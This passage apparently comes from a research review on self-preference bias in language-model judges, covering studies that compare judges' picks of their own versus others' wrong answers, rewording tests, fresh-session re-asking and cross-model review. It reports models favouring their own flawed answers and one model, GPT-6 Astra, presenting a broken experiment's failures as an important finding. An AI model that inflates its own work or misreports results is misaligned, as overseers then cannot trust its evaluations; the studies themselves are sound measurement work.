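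Wataoka and colleagues took 33,000 conversations in which people had compared replies by two models, and had eight of those models judge the same replies. Every judge whose perplexity they could measure found its own replies more predictable on average than those of other models. Most of these judges also favoured predictable replies, several of them more strongly than people did. Among pairs of replies with the same difference in perplexity, most judges chose their own reply about as often as they chose another model's.

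If this is right, hiding the author isn't enough to remove the bias, because the judge isn't recognising the text as its own in the first place. The bias would also extend to text by other models with similar training, and a judge might undervalue its own text if that text was unusual.

The main weakness of this analysis is that it omits GPT-4, which had by far the largest self-preference, because OpenAI didn't provide the necessary probabilities. GPT-4 chose its own reply 94% of the time when people had preferred it, and 58% of the time when people had preferred the other. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 said it couldn't see the user's surroundings, then gave a list. As the judge, it preferred this reply to GPT-3.5's plain list, which people liked better. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have been judging replies by how well they fitted its own policies,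 which is not quite the same as finding them predictable.

Perplexity also seems to explain only part of judges' preferences. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, so perplexity accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, English answers still did better against Chinese answers than against other English ones.

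Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested both explanations on three tasks. In one, judges said whether pieces of code would pass particular tests, and a computer program could check their answers. Pombal and colleagues took the tests that the code had failed and calculated

ratio = share wrongly passed in the judge's own code ÷ share wrongly passed in code by unrelated models

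A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If familiarity fully explained self-preference, the ratio should be close to 1 among texts of similar perplexity. It was 1.48 in the lowest-perplexity quarter of the code. The same quarter of the other two tasks showed little self-preference to explain, with ratios of 0.94 for following instructions, which programs could also check, and 1.03 for medical advice, where a majority vote of five judge models stood in for the right answer. The estimates for higher-perplexity texts were too uncertain to test the familiarity explanation.

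The results for recognition look stronger. The ratio was 1.88 for code that the judges identified as their own and 0.72 for code that they did not. On the instructions task, the difference was small enough to be chance. The large difference for code may not be due to recognition, given what St. Amand and colleagues found about quality. A judge may be more likely both to pass a piece of code and to claim it because it mistakenly thinks the code is correct.

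### Replacing words and paraphrasing

Changing the text should help show what judges respond to. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and give a short reason for each answer. They then gave a judge its own answer and another model's, and looked at the cases where only the other model's answer was correct. A judge that chooses its own answer in these cases shows harmful self-preference.

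The more a judge recognised its own wrong answers, the more it preferred them (a correlation of 0.63). Mahbub and Feng then had a separate model replace two words in the judge's reason with synonyms. This reduced recognition and harmful self-preference in their five main judges. The table gives the figures for four more judges they tested later.

| Judge | Recognised its own answer, before and after | Chose the right answer when its own was wrong, before and after |
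|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3%, 7.1% | 26.8%, 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0%, 65.9% | 28.8%, 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2%, 72.9% | 28.3%, 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2%, 42.8% | 60.6%, 63.9% |

The judges improved by only three to seven percentage points, and three of the four still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. The size of the improvement also didn't correspond to the loss of recognition. Mistral improved the most, although its recognition barely changed. It had originally chosen its own wrong answers 73% of the time while recognising its answers only 8% of the time. These two figures cover different sets of answers, but recognition that a model can report seems unlikely to be the main cause of Mistral's preference.

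Because the replacements could have made the answers worse, Mahbub and Feng also had each judge compare the same answers when neither was its own. The new words affected these choices much less. Thirty human annotators compared 500 answers before and after the change and found no difference in quality. The effect was therefore specific to the judge's own text, but this doesn't distinguish recognition from familiarity, because an unexpected synonym also raises perplexity.

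Mahbub and Feng next tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both were in its own words. Recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. Both explanations predict that self-preference would fall, since the two answers should now look equally familiar and equally like the judge's work.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that the judges were now choosing the answer they agreed with, and call this "shared belief". A model that has picked option B will usually still think B is right when it sees the question again, regardless of who defends it or in what style. Style still had some influence. When they swapped the reasons, so that the rival's correct option came with a reason written by the judge, the three stronger judges became more willing to choose that option.

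Changing the style of code also helped in some cases. Mahbub and Feng had another model rewrite Llama 3.3 70B's programs without changing their behaviour. Llama then correctly chose GPT-4o's program over its own faulty one 50% of the time, up from 39%. Rewriting programs by Phi-3.5 Mini, a small model, brought no improvement.

### Rewording a claim before asking again

In a re-asking test, the result is valid if the model endorses its claim again because it still believes it. Rewording the claim should remove the influence of style without changing that belief. Rewording is therefore most useful for long answers, which have more room for characteristic wording. A claim such as "13 is a factor of 9677" has almost no style to remove. Chae and colleagues avoided style altogether by using ready-made story ideas, but a factual claim always needs some wording.

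The model under test should not do the rewording, because it would probably put the claim back into its own style. Another model can do it, as in Mahbub and Feng's synonym test, but the result may then resemble that model's writing.

The greater danger is that rewording changes what the claim says. Mahbub and Feng could safely replace words in a reason because the chosen option, which determined whether the answer was right, stayed the same. A one-sentence claim has no separate option to keep fixed, so replacing "attended" with "graduated from" can make a true claim false, and replacing "causes" with "is linked to" can make a false one true. If the model then changes its verdict, it may be judging both versions correctly. The tester therefore has to check both the original and the reworded claim against a reliable source.

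Even a faithful rewording can change a verdict by making the claim clearer or more awkward. Testers can estimate this effect by rewording claims from other authors in the same way. If the model's rejection rate rises just as much for those claims, the new wording caused the increase, and testers can't tell from it whether the model had been favouring its own text.

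## How much self-preference remains after quality and judging errors are accounted for

A judge may pick its own answer because it favours its own text, because that answer is better, or because it can't tell which answer is better. Early studies of self-preference did not separate these causes, and later ones subtracted the effect of quality. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) also subtracted the effect of judging errors, which removed about 90% of the measured bias.

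### How often a judge picks its own answer

The simplest measure is

raw rate = comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer ÷ all comparisons

Suppose a judge compares its answers with a rival model's on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two answers to each question is right. The judge's verdicts are:

| | Judge's answer is right | Rival's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks its own answer | 66 | 18 |
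| Judge picks the rival's answer | 4 | 12 |

The judge picked its own answers in 84% of the comparisons, an apparent self-preference of 34 percentage points over an even split. Its answers were right 70% of the time, so a judge that made no mistakes would have picked them in 70% of the comparisons. That accounts for 20 of the 34 points and leaves 14 to explain.

A better model should therefore pick its own answers more often. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this with eleven open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model answered the mathematics problems in MATH500, the multiple-choice questions in MMLU and the programming tasks in MBPP+. It then judged its answers against those of seven other models, without being told which model had written each answer. The seven models were the same for every judge, because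 any model will pick its own answers more often when the alternatives are weak.

Chen, Wei and colleagues let the judges declare a tie. They also ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the judge picked a different answer each time. Models that were better at a task picked their own answers more often (correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 on the three sets) and were also better at picking the right answer (0.71 to 0.90).

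### Separating right choices from wrong ones

These tasks have known answers, so Chen, Wei and colleagues could check whether a judge was right to pick itself. They used two measures, both limited to questions where exactly one of the two answers was right:

legitimate share = own right answers picked ÷ all own answers picked

harmful rate = own wrong answers picked ÷ all own wrong answers

In the example, the legitimate share is 66/84, or 79%, and the harmful rate is 18/30, or 60%.

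On MATH500, the legitimate share was 97% for Qwen2.5-72B and 95% for Llama-3.3-70B. On the other two sets, both models scored between 81% and 89%. So these strong models picked their own answers mostly because those answers were right. But Qwen2.5-72B still picked its own answer when it was wrong and its rival was right 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU.

Both results can hold because a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong. Suppose a model is wrong in 5 of 100 disagreements and picks its own answer in 4 of those 5. Its harmful rate is 80%, but those 4 bad choices barely lower its overall accuracy as a judge because it also makes more than 90 good ones.

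Chen, Wei and colleagues contrast the 86% with the model's raw rate on MATH500, which was 55%. The two percentages cover different comparisons, so the 31-point gap does not measure bias. The 86% covers only cases where the judge should have picked the rival, while the 55% includes all the questions that both models got right or both got wrong, where a fair judge could often declare a tie.

Stronger models had higher harmful rates, clearly on mathematics and factual questions and less clearly on code. Chen, Wei and colleagues see this as overconfidence that could lead strong models to dismiss better answers from others. But the few questions a strong model gets wrong are probably also the hardest for it to judge, so it might pick a wrong answer to them no matter who wrote it.

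A formula from Roytburg and colleagues shows how the harmful rate relates to the raw rate. Let *a* be the share of questions on which the judge's answer is the right one, *h* the harmful rate, and *g* the share of its own right answers that the judge picks. Then

raw rate − *a* = (1 − *a*) × *h* − *a* × (1 − *g*)

In the example, (1 − *a*) × *h* is 0.30 × 0.60, or 18 points of undeserved credit. The judge also failed to credit 4 of its own right answers, and subtracting those 4 points leaves the 14 found earlier.

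Because these errors offset each other, an inaccurate judge can pick itself less often than it deserves. If the judge in the example had tossed a coin each time, it would have picked itself about 50 times instead of the 70 it deserved. Its harmful rate would still have been about 50%, even though a coin toss involves no preference. A judge can therefore give itself undeserved credit without having a high raw rate, and a high harmful rate can result from poor judging rather than bias.

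### A panel of judges in place of known answers

Many tasks, such as giving advice or writing a letter, have no answer key. For these, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, asked three other models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) which of two answers was better, and took the majority's choice as correct. Their measure, the DBG score, is

DBG = judge's raw rate − share of comparisons in which the panel picks the judge's answer

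The letters stand for the difference between the biased judge and the "gold" judge. This is the same subtraction as 84 − 70 in the example, except that a panel replaces the answer key.

Comparing a model's choices with the panel's can change whether the model seems biased towards itself. When Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B answered the open-ended instructions in a collection called AlpacaEval, Qwen picked its own answers 52.3% of the time. Qwen seems slightly biased towards itself when compared with Llama, which picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, but the panel picked them 54.5% of the time, more often than Qwen did.

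Chen, Wang and colleagues compared the panel's choices with those of human annotators on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The panel preferred the larger model's answer in 66% of pairs and the annotators preferred it in 63%, but they agreed on only 74 pairs. Two raters choosing independently at those rates would agree on about 54. The panel is therefore a rough guide to human preferences, and DBG scores of two or three points are too small to mean much.

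The theory behind the score treats each judgement as a matter of quality plus bias. Let *δ* be the difference in quality between the judge's answer and the rival's, and let *b* be the extra credit the judge gives to its own. The judge picks its own answer with probability σ(*δ* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. An unbiased judge would do so with probability σ(*δ*), so

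DBG = average of [σ(*δ* + *b*) − σ(*δ*)]

The same bias therefore has less effect when the answers are far apart in quality. With *b* = 0.4 and equally good answers (*δ* = 0), the probability that the judge picks its own answer rises from 50% to about 60%. If its answer is much better (*δ* = 3), the probability rises only from 95.3% to 96.8%. The panel picked answers by QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, over Llama-3.1-70B's 92.4% of the time, and QwQ itself picked them 93.0% of the time. Its score of 0.6 points may be low only because there was little room for bias to appear.

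The theory also assumes that bias is the judge's only source of error, which isn't true of small models. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points against Llama-3.1-70B, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models have less self-preference, which seems to contradict the high harmful rates of strong models on MATH500.

However, a judge that picks at random will pick itself half the time, no matter how bad its answers are. If the panel preferred such a judge's answers in only 8% of comparisons, its DBG score would be 42 points even with no self-preference. The large Qwen models gave better answers, which lowered the highest DBG score they could get.

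### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Whether a judge favours itself or just judges badly depends on what it does with someone else's mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues took the questions on which the judge's answer lost to the rival's. They kept the question and the rival's better answer, but replaced the judge's answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. If the judge picks this substitute just as often as it picked its own answer, authorship can't be the reason for its mistakes. This is the matched comparison:

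excess = *h* − *m*

where *m* is the rate at which the judge picks the substitutes.

In the example, the judge picked 18 of its 30 wrong answers. If it picks 15 of the 30 substitutes, *h* is 60%, *m* is 50% and the excess is 10 points. The judge would probably have made 15 of its 18 mistakes anyway, so its own authorship might explain the other 3.

Roytburg and colleagues used the probability that the judge gave to each answer instead of counting its final choices. They averaged over both orders of the answers and, when several models had failed the same question, over all the available substitutes. They applied the method to four earlier studies: one by Chen and Wei's team, one by Chen and Wang's team, Panickssery and colleagues' news-summary experiment, and Mahbub and Feng's reading-comprehension test. In all, the work covered 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs of answers.

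The results varied widely. In this table, the figures for other models' answers follow from the reported harmful rates and excesses:

| Judge and task | Picked its own losing answer | Picked another model's losing answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 points |
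| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 points |

Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had the 41.7-point DBG score, picked losing answers over the same opponent's about half the time, as random guessing would, whether or not it had written them. Gemma-2-9B picked its own losing answers more than twice as often as other models' losing answers, while Qwen2.5-7B picked other models' nearly as often as its own. Comparing only how often these two models picked their own losing answers would miss this difference, because Gemma's rate is just 6 points higher.

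Qwen2.5-72B's preference on MATH500 also remained, though its harmful rate in this table is 54.1%, not 86%. The main reason for the difference is probably that the 86% counts final choices. A judge that gives its own answer a 55% chance on every question will pick it every time if it chooses the likelier option. The matched comparison also had only 20 questions.

The substitute answers have to be about as bad as the ones they replace. Judges that often beat their rivals did tend to get substitutes from models that also often beat those rivals (a correlation of 0.85). Leaving out substitutes from the judge's own model family made little difference, so the judges were not simply favouring related models as much as themselves.

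Matching is less reliable on tasks with no right answer, because two losing answers can lose by different margins. Gemma's own answers to the AlpacaEval instructions may have lost narrowly while the substitutes lost clearly. Some of its 22.9-point excess could then reflect correct judgement of quality.

In the rerun of the news-summary experiment, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own losing summaries 18 to 23 points less often than other models' losing summaries, so neither showed any sign of favouring itself in this comparison. The same problem could work in the other direction here, because GPT-4's substitutes came from newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Llama 3.1, and may just have been better.

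### What the figure of 90% means

Roytburg and colleagues describe their main result in conflicting ways. In the abstract, they write that 51% of examples remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which sounds as if nearly all the bias survived. In the introduction, however, they attribute the 89.6% to judging errors, and in the conclusion they write that only 10.4% of the bias exceeds the control.

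Their detailed results support the introduction and the conclusion. They cover 54 judge-task combinations, and the excess is statistically significant in 28 (52%). The 89.6% matches the average percentage reduction across the 50 combinations outside the news summaries. Some reductions exceed 100% because the judge picked its own losing answer less often than it picked the substitutes. Counting those as 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

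Across the same 50 combinations, the judges gave their own losing answers an average 39% chance of winning. That is about 5 percentage points more than they gave other models' losing answers, so most of the 39% was not self-preference.

A model can have a real preference for its own work even when the result isn't statistically significant, especially in a small sample. Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 9.4 points on MATH500, but the result narrowly missed significance with only 29 questions.

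Roytburg and colleagues cite the judges' uncertainty as further evidence that poor judging is the main cause. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of each vote, and found that judges were about as uncertain about their own losing answers as about the substitutes (a correlation of 0.85 across judges and tasks). This adds little, because entropy doesn't show which answer a judge leans towards. A judge that gives its own answer a 60% chance and a substitute a 40% chance has the same entropy in both votes, yet it favours itself.

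### Where a preference remains

The surviving preference is concentrated in larger models. On MMLU, the excess for the Qwen2.5 models rises steadily with size:

| Qwen2.5 model | Picked its own wrong answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| 7B | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| 14B | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
| 32B | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| 72B | 62.0% | 19.3 points |

The harmful rate alone wouldn't have shown this clearly, since the smallest model already picked its own wrong answer more than half the time. Ranking models by harmful rate can also put them in the wrong order. On the programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest harmful rates, at 25.8%, but the largest excess, at 10.3 points.

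The excess may also come from the judge repeating its original error. If it still treats option C as correct, it will pick its own argument for C over the right answer, but may reject a substitute that argues for option D. Mahbub and Feng's idea of shared belief would explain this without any preference for the judge's own text.

Roytburg and colleagues tested this by using only substitutes that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the mathematics, factual and programming tasks, three of the eleven judges still favoured their own version: Llama-3.3-70B by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9. For the other eight, the excess was about zero or negative. So shared belief can't fully explain the three large models' preference for their own answers, and the reasoning or wording of those answers must also have mattered.

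These averages call for some caution because the same appendix lists an excess of −6.8 points for Gemma-2-27B with all the substitutes included, whereas the model's three results in the main table average +3.6.

Mahbub and Feng tried to reduce self-preference by changing the wording, but the rerun of their reading-comprehension test found it in only one of three judges. Llama 4 Scout picked its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, by 6.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B picked other models' wrong answers more often than their own, by 6.5 and 7.6 points. Hiding a judge's style can't reduce self-preference if the judge has none, so developers need to run the matched comparison before choosing a remedy as well as afterwards.

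Chen, Wang and colleagues tried a similar remedy. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style and removed it from the panel, since it had written part of the material. The DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the version of Llama-3.1-8B without chat training, and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. They had no matched comparison, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from less favouritism and how much from the rewritten answers being easier to compare.

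Self-preference would also be hard to tell apart from poor judging if current models judged their own work on realistic tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

An example from an earlier round of these tests shows how self-preference could be confused with judging errors. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave Claude Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's style and asked it to design a graphic. It produced a cluttered graph, while an Epoch designer produced a simple one. A model that can't identify why the simple graph is better might prefer its own cluttered one, but it might prefer another model's just as readily.

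In the same round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with an answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported the failures as an important finding about the models. This could equally be bias toward its own experiment or a general weakness in spotting flawed set-ups. To tell them apart, Hong and colleagues would have to show GPT-6 Astra the same mistake in another model's experiment.

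### Reasoning before the verdict

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict has more chance to find its own mistake. Chen, Wei and colleagues compared judges that answered immediately, judges told to reason step by step, and models that DeepSeek trained to reason at length. Reasoning lowered the rate of harmful self-preference, and the models trained to reason had the lowest rates. The relative improvement was larger on mathematics and code than on factual questions.

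Chen, Wang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from training models to reason. The ordinary Qwen2.5-32B had a DBG score of 2.6 points, while two reasoning models built on the same base scored 4.8 and 0.6. The model that scored 0.6 was QwQ, whose answers left little room for bias. The reasoning models shared Llama and Qwen base models with the ordinary ones but had further training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer reasoning.

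Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison with and without step-by-step reasoning for five judges, this time with the matched control. Averaging their results gives:

| Five judges, average | Picked own wrong answer, without and with reasoning | Excess, without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 37.8%, 36.9% | 2.1, 8.5 points |
| MMLU | 56.3%, 60.2% | 12.8, 2.7 points |
| MBPP+ | 30.9%, 28.7% | 4.8, 2.1 points |

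They conclude that the evidence for reasoning is limited, partly because self-preference rose on MMLU. The harmful rate did rise there, but the excess fell for all five judges. When they reasoned, the judges seem to have accepted more wrong answers in general while favouring their own less. On mathematics, the harmful rate hardly changed but the excess rose, mainly because of the two smaller Qwen models. Qwen2.5-14B's excess went from −2.8 points to 18.4.

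The samples with and without reasoning differed greatly in size. On MMLU, for example, Qwen2.5-32B judged 66 of its wrong answers without reasoning and 765 with it. The changes could therefore come partly from differences in the questions sampled.

The studies suggest that reasoning often makes a judge more accurate, but they don't show that it reliably makes the judge impartial. Khullar and colleagues found that longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce lenient ratings of code. Greater accuracy is still useful for re-asking, so a tester who wants to know whether a model can detect an error should let it reason before it answers, as long as it can do so for every claim in the test.

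### From choosing an answer to checking a claim

In almost all of these results, judges chose between two answers, whereas re-asking usually presents one claim. Chen, Wei and colleagues leave the scoring of single answers to future work. A model's choice between two answers doesn't show how it would judge either one alone. For example, it might prefer a neat but false argument that 9677 is divisible by 13 to another model's unsupported statement that the number is prime, and still answer no when asked whether 9677 is divisible by 13.

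When a model picks its own wrong answer over a right one, it also has the right answer in front of it. If it saw only its own false claim, it would have to find the error without that help, so it could endorse the claim more often. But it could also reject the claim without having to accept a rival's, which could make rejection more likely. A harmful rate of 60% on pairs therefore doesn't imply that the model would reject 40% of its false claims when shown them alone.

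Rubric-based judging, in which a judge checks one text at a time against a list of criteria, is closer to re-asking. Pombal and colleagues' ratio already includes a kind of matched comparison, because it compares a judge's errors on its own code with its errors on unrelated models' code. The ratio was 1.48 for the most predictable code, so a judge that wrongly passed 20% of the failing tests in other models' code would wrongly pass about 30% in its own. Their other two tasks showed little such difference. A preference can therefore affect verdicts on single texts, but it doesn't do so on every task.

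After adjusting for quality, Chae and colleagues found no reliable shared preference in their unlabelled scores, which also came from judging one item at a time.

If the average from the matched comparisons carried over to single claims, a model that endorsed 39 of 100 false claims of its own would endorse about 34 of 100 from another model. Only about 5 of the 39 endorsements would then depend on who wrote the claim, and the model would make the rest because it couldn't see the error or believed the claim. With the judges that showed the strongest preferences, such as Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, more than 20 could depend on who wrote the claim, enough to make a capable model seem unable to detect many errors that it would catch in another model's work.

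## What a new session leaves unchanged, and when a different reviewer helps

A new session removes the conversation but runs the same model, with the same weights (the numbers set in training that hold what the model has learned). A fact the model never learned, or learned wrongly, will be missing or wrong in every session. If the model tends to make a certain reasoning error, it may repeat that error when it checks the result.

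Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted errors that return in this way. They had open models from the Qwen and Llama families answer trivia and science questions. For every wrong answer, they asked the question 15 more times, with some randomness in how the model chose its words. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 new answers meant the same as the first. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts than small models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

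One of the detection methods they tried is close to re-asking. They asked the model whether its answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "True". Averaged over four models and two sets of questions, this method had an AUROC of 0.79 when the wrong answers varied and 0.66 when they were self-consistent, where 0.5 is chance. The models still had some ability to detect their self-consistent errors, but not much.

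If a model endorses a claim a second time, this is therefore weak evidence that the claim is true. Its strength depends on how often the model endorses false claims:

odds that the claim is true, after = odds before × (share of true claims endorsed ÷ share of false claims endorsed)

Suppose 70% of a model's claims are true, and in a new session the model endorses 95% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones. An endorsement then raises the chance that a claim is true from 70% to only 73%. A third or fourth session would add even less, because whatever led the model to accept a false claim once is likely to do so again.

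Re-asking has more to offer when a claim is easier to check than to produce, like the false factors of 9677. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. The models checked their own answers, answers from their own model family and answers from other families. The researchers measured

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

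If 60% of a model's answers are right, and 75% of those that pass a check are right, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers. Across all the checks, gains were larger on mathematics and logic puzzles than on questions of knowledge. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but checking a date takes about the same knowledge as recalling it.

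Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models gain little from checking their answers afterward because they already check while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. If a reasoning model's final answer contains an error, the model may therefore have already checked its work once and missed it.

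### Reviewing in the same session or a new one

Song tested whether a model reviews a text better without the earlier conversation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote thirty texts (ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts), which contained 150 planted errors. For example, a function for counting business days included Saturdays, and a script credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created. The same model then reviewed each text three times under each of four conditions.

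The scores are F1 scores, which combine two measures:

precision = reported problems that match a planted error ÷ all reported problems

recall = planted errors found ÷ all planted errors

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a review reports four problems and two of them match planted errors, its precision is 50%. The text contains five errors, so the review's recall is 40% and its F1 is 44%. Song calculated these scores for each review and then averaged them.

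| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Only the last of the three differences from the top row is statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that a new session is better than asking for a review in the original one.

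The records also have problems, which Song disclosed in a revised version of the paper. They contain no raw model output, because another Claude session transcribed the findings into files. In one run of the single same-session reviews, 92% of the descriptions appear word for word in the script that wrote those files. Song couldn't confirm that they were unedited model output, so he left the run out. It scored 19.4%, well below the other two runs (25.7% and 28.6%). If it had been included, the new session would also have scored significantly higher than the single same-session review. Song describes the remaining runs as unverified, so even the result that still stands depends on records that nobody can check.

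The second review also had a handicap unrelated to the session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up from October, gives the planned wording of the request, which told the model to focus on parts it had not mentioned before. Song scored the two reviews separately, so a model that followed this instruction would have lost credit in the second review for errors it had already reported. Comparing pairs of reviews is fairer. In the first run, the two same-session reviews together matched 35% of the planted errors. Pairs of new-session reviews matched between 30% and 43%, depending on the runs, so they had no clear advantage.

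Some of the scoring may have worked against the new session, because the matching program looked for Korean keywords and many new-session reviews of the Korean texts were in English. The program could also credit a review for pointing to the right line without identifying the error.

### What a reviewer loses without the conversation

Farrag (2026), in *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review*, varied the conversation more cleanly, because every review took place in a new session. The study used 47 public software design documents, each with nine planted defects and a scripted conversation between a developer and a model. Claude Opus reviewed each document three times without the conversation and three times with it, and the prompt presented the conversation as the model's own earlier exchange. Three other model sessions, each from a different family, judged which defects Opus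 had found.

Some defects were visible in the document itself, such as a claim of ten events above a list of twelve. Claude found 87.5% of these with the conversation in view and 88.4% without it, so seeing the conversation did no measurable harm. The reviewer in this experiment had not written the design, so the result is consistent with the finding that models rate their own patches more leniently when the patches appear in their own turn.

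Other defects were decisions that the developer had made in the conversation but left out of the document. Claude found 94.8% of them with the conversation and 62.4% without it. More sessions without the conversation would hardly have helped, because those reviews found 79 of the 141 missing decisions every time, 43 never, and only 19 some of the time. With the conversation, Claude usually found the 43 that the other reviews never did, so it had missed them for lack of information rather than ability.

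In a third group, the document contradicted the developer's request, for instance by setting a limit of five minutes instead of 60 seconds. In 423 opportunities, Claude caught the contradiction once without the conversation and 416 times with it. As with the flight lists, the tester has to supply what the claim depends on, in this case the developer's request.

### Accepting corrections to one's own draft

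A review can also fail when the reviewer finds the error but the author refuses the correction. Guey and Bougault (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* with IFEval, a collection of writing tasks whose conditions a program can check, such as using only capital letters or including a given word.

A model wrote a draft, and the program identified any condition that the draft broke. The researchers then generated small edits and used the program to find one that met the condition without breaking another. The model that wrote the draft chose whether to accept this edit in its original conversation, and a different model was given the same choice in a new conversation. The program had already established that the edit fixed a fault in the draft, so the researchers could measure bias without relying on a language model that might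 itself be biased to judge which version was right.

Across 85 drafts, four mid-sized models rejected 15.3% of the verified fixes in the conversation where they had written the draft, and 20.4% in a new conversation. If the models defended their own work, the first rate should have been higher. The difference was −5.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), so the true effect could be zero, or a small reluctance to accept corrections in the original conversation.

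The comparison has a serious flaw, which Guey and Bougault acknowledge. The reviewer in the new conversation always came from a different model family, and some families are stricter than others. The models that wrote the drafts rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of the fixes across all four families. The outside reviewers' rates ranged from 8.8% for drafts by GPT-4o mini to 43.6% for drafts by Llama 3.3 70B. The average gap therefore depends heavily on which reviewer got which drafts.

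They propose having all the other model families review each draft, which would even out the differences in strictness. But this would still change both the model and the conversation at once. The missing condition is having the model that wrote the draft review it in a new session, with no sign that the draft is its own.

The program also checks only the listed conditions. One author rejected an edit that added the required name to a limerick because the edit spoiled the rhyme, which may have been a sensible decision. Accepting a ready-made correction is also easier than finding an error, so a model could do well on this test and still endorse its false claims when re-asked.

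### Adding a reviewer from another company

In the October follow-up, Song gave the same thirty texts to GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None had a significantly higher F1 than Claude in a new session. GPT-5.4 came closest to doing so, with an F1 of 32.3% against Claude's 28.6%.

The models did find partly different errors. In the first run, when both saw only the text, Claude matched 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 matched 64, with 35 in common. Together they matched 85, or 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude together matched 42.7%, which is 14 percentage points fewer (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0). These are the highest results for a mixed pair and a Claude pair. With other combinations of runs, mixed pairs matched as few as 44.7% and Claude pairs as few as 30.0%. The Claude reviews also come from the same unverified records as before.

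GPT-5.4 found more errors than Claude when each reviewed alone. Replacing one of Claude's two reviews with one by GPT-5.4 therefore makes the pair more varied and also makes one reviewer more able, so any gain may not come from the models' different blind spots.

If variety matters, the mixed pair should also beat two reviews by GPT-5.4. Song could compare the two pairs on the 29 texts for which no session had failed. The mixed pair matched 82 of 145 errors and the GPT-5.4 pair matched 76, a difference of 4.1 points (confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). GPT-5.4's ability could therefore explain most or all of the improvement. A better test would pair Claude with a different model that finds about as many errors as Claude does. Gemini 2.5 Pro would be a reasonable choice, since its F1 was 29.0% when it saw only the text.

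Claude and GPT-5.4 also found more of the same errors than independent reviewers would. If one model's chance of finding an error had not depended on whether the other found it, the two should have found about 96 errors between them instead of 85. Some errors were evidently hard for both. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total to only 87.

A different model can also wrongly reject a claim because of gaps in its own knowledge. Song used keywords to classify 1,995 false alarms from the three outside models, and attributed 187 to the reviewer's background knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer had reported that a feature or tool associated with Claude did not exist.

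### Different models, same wrong answers

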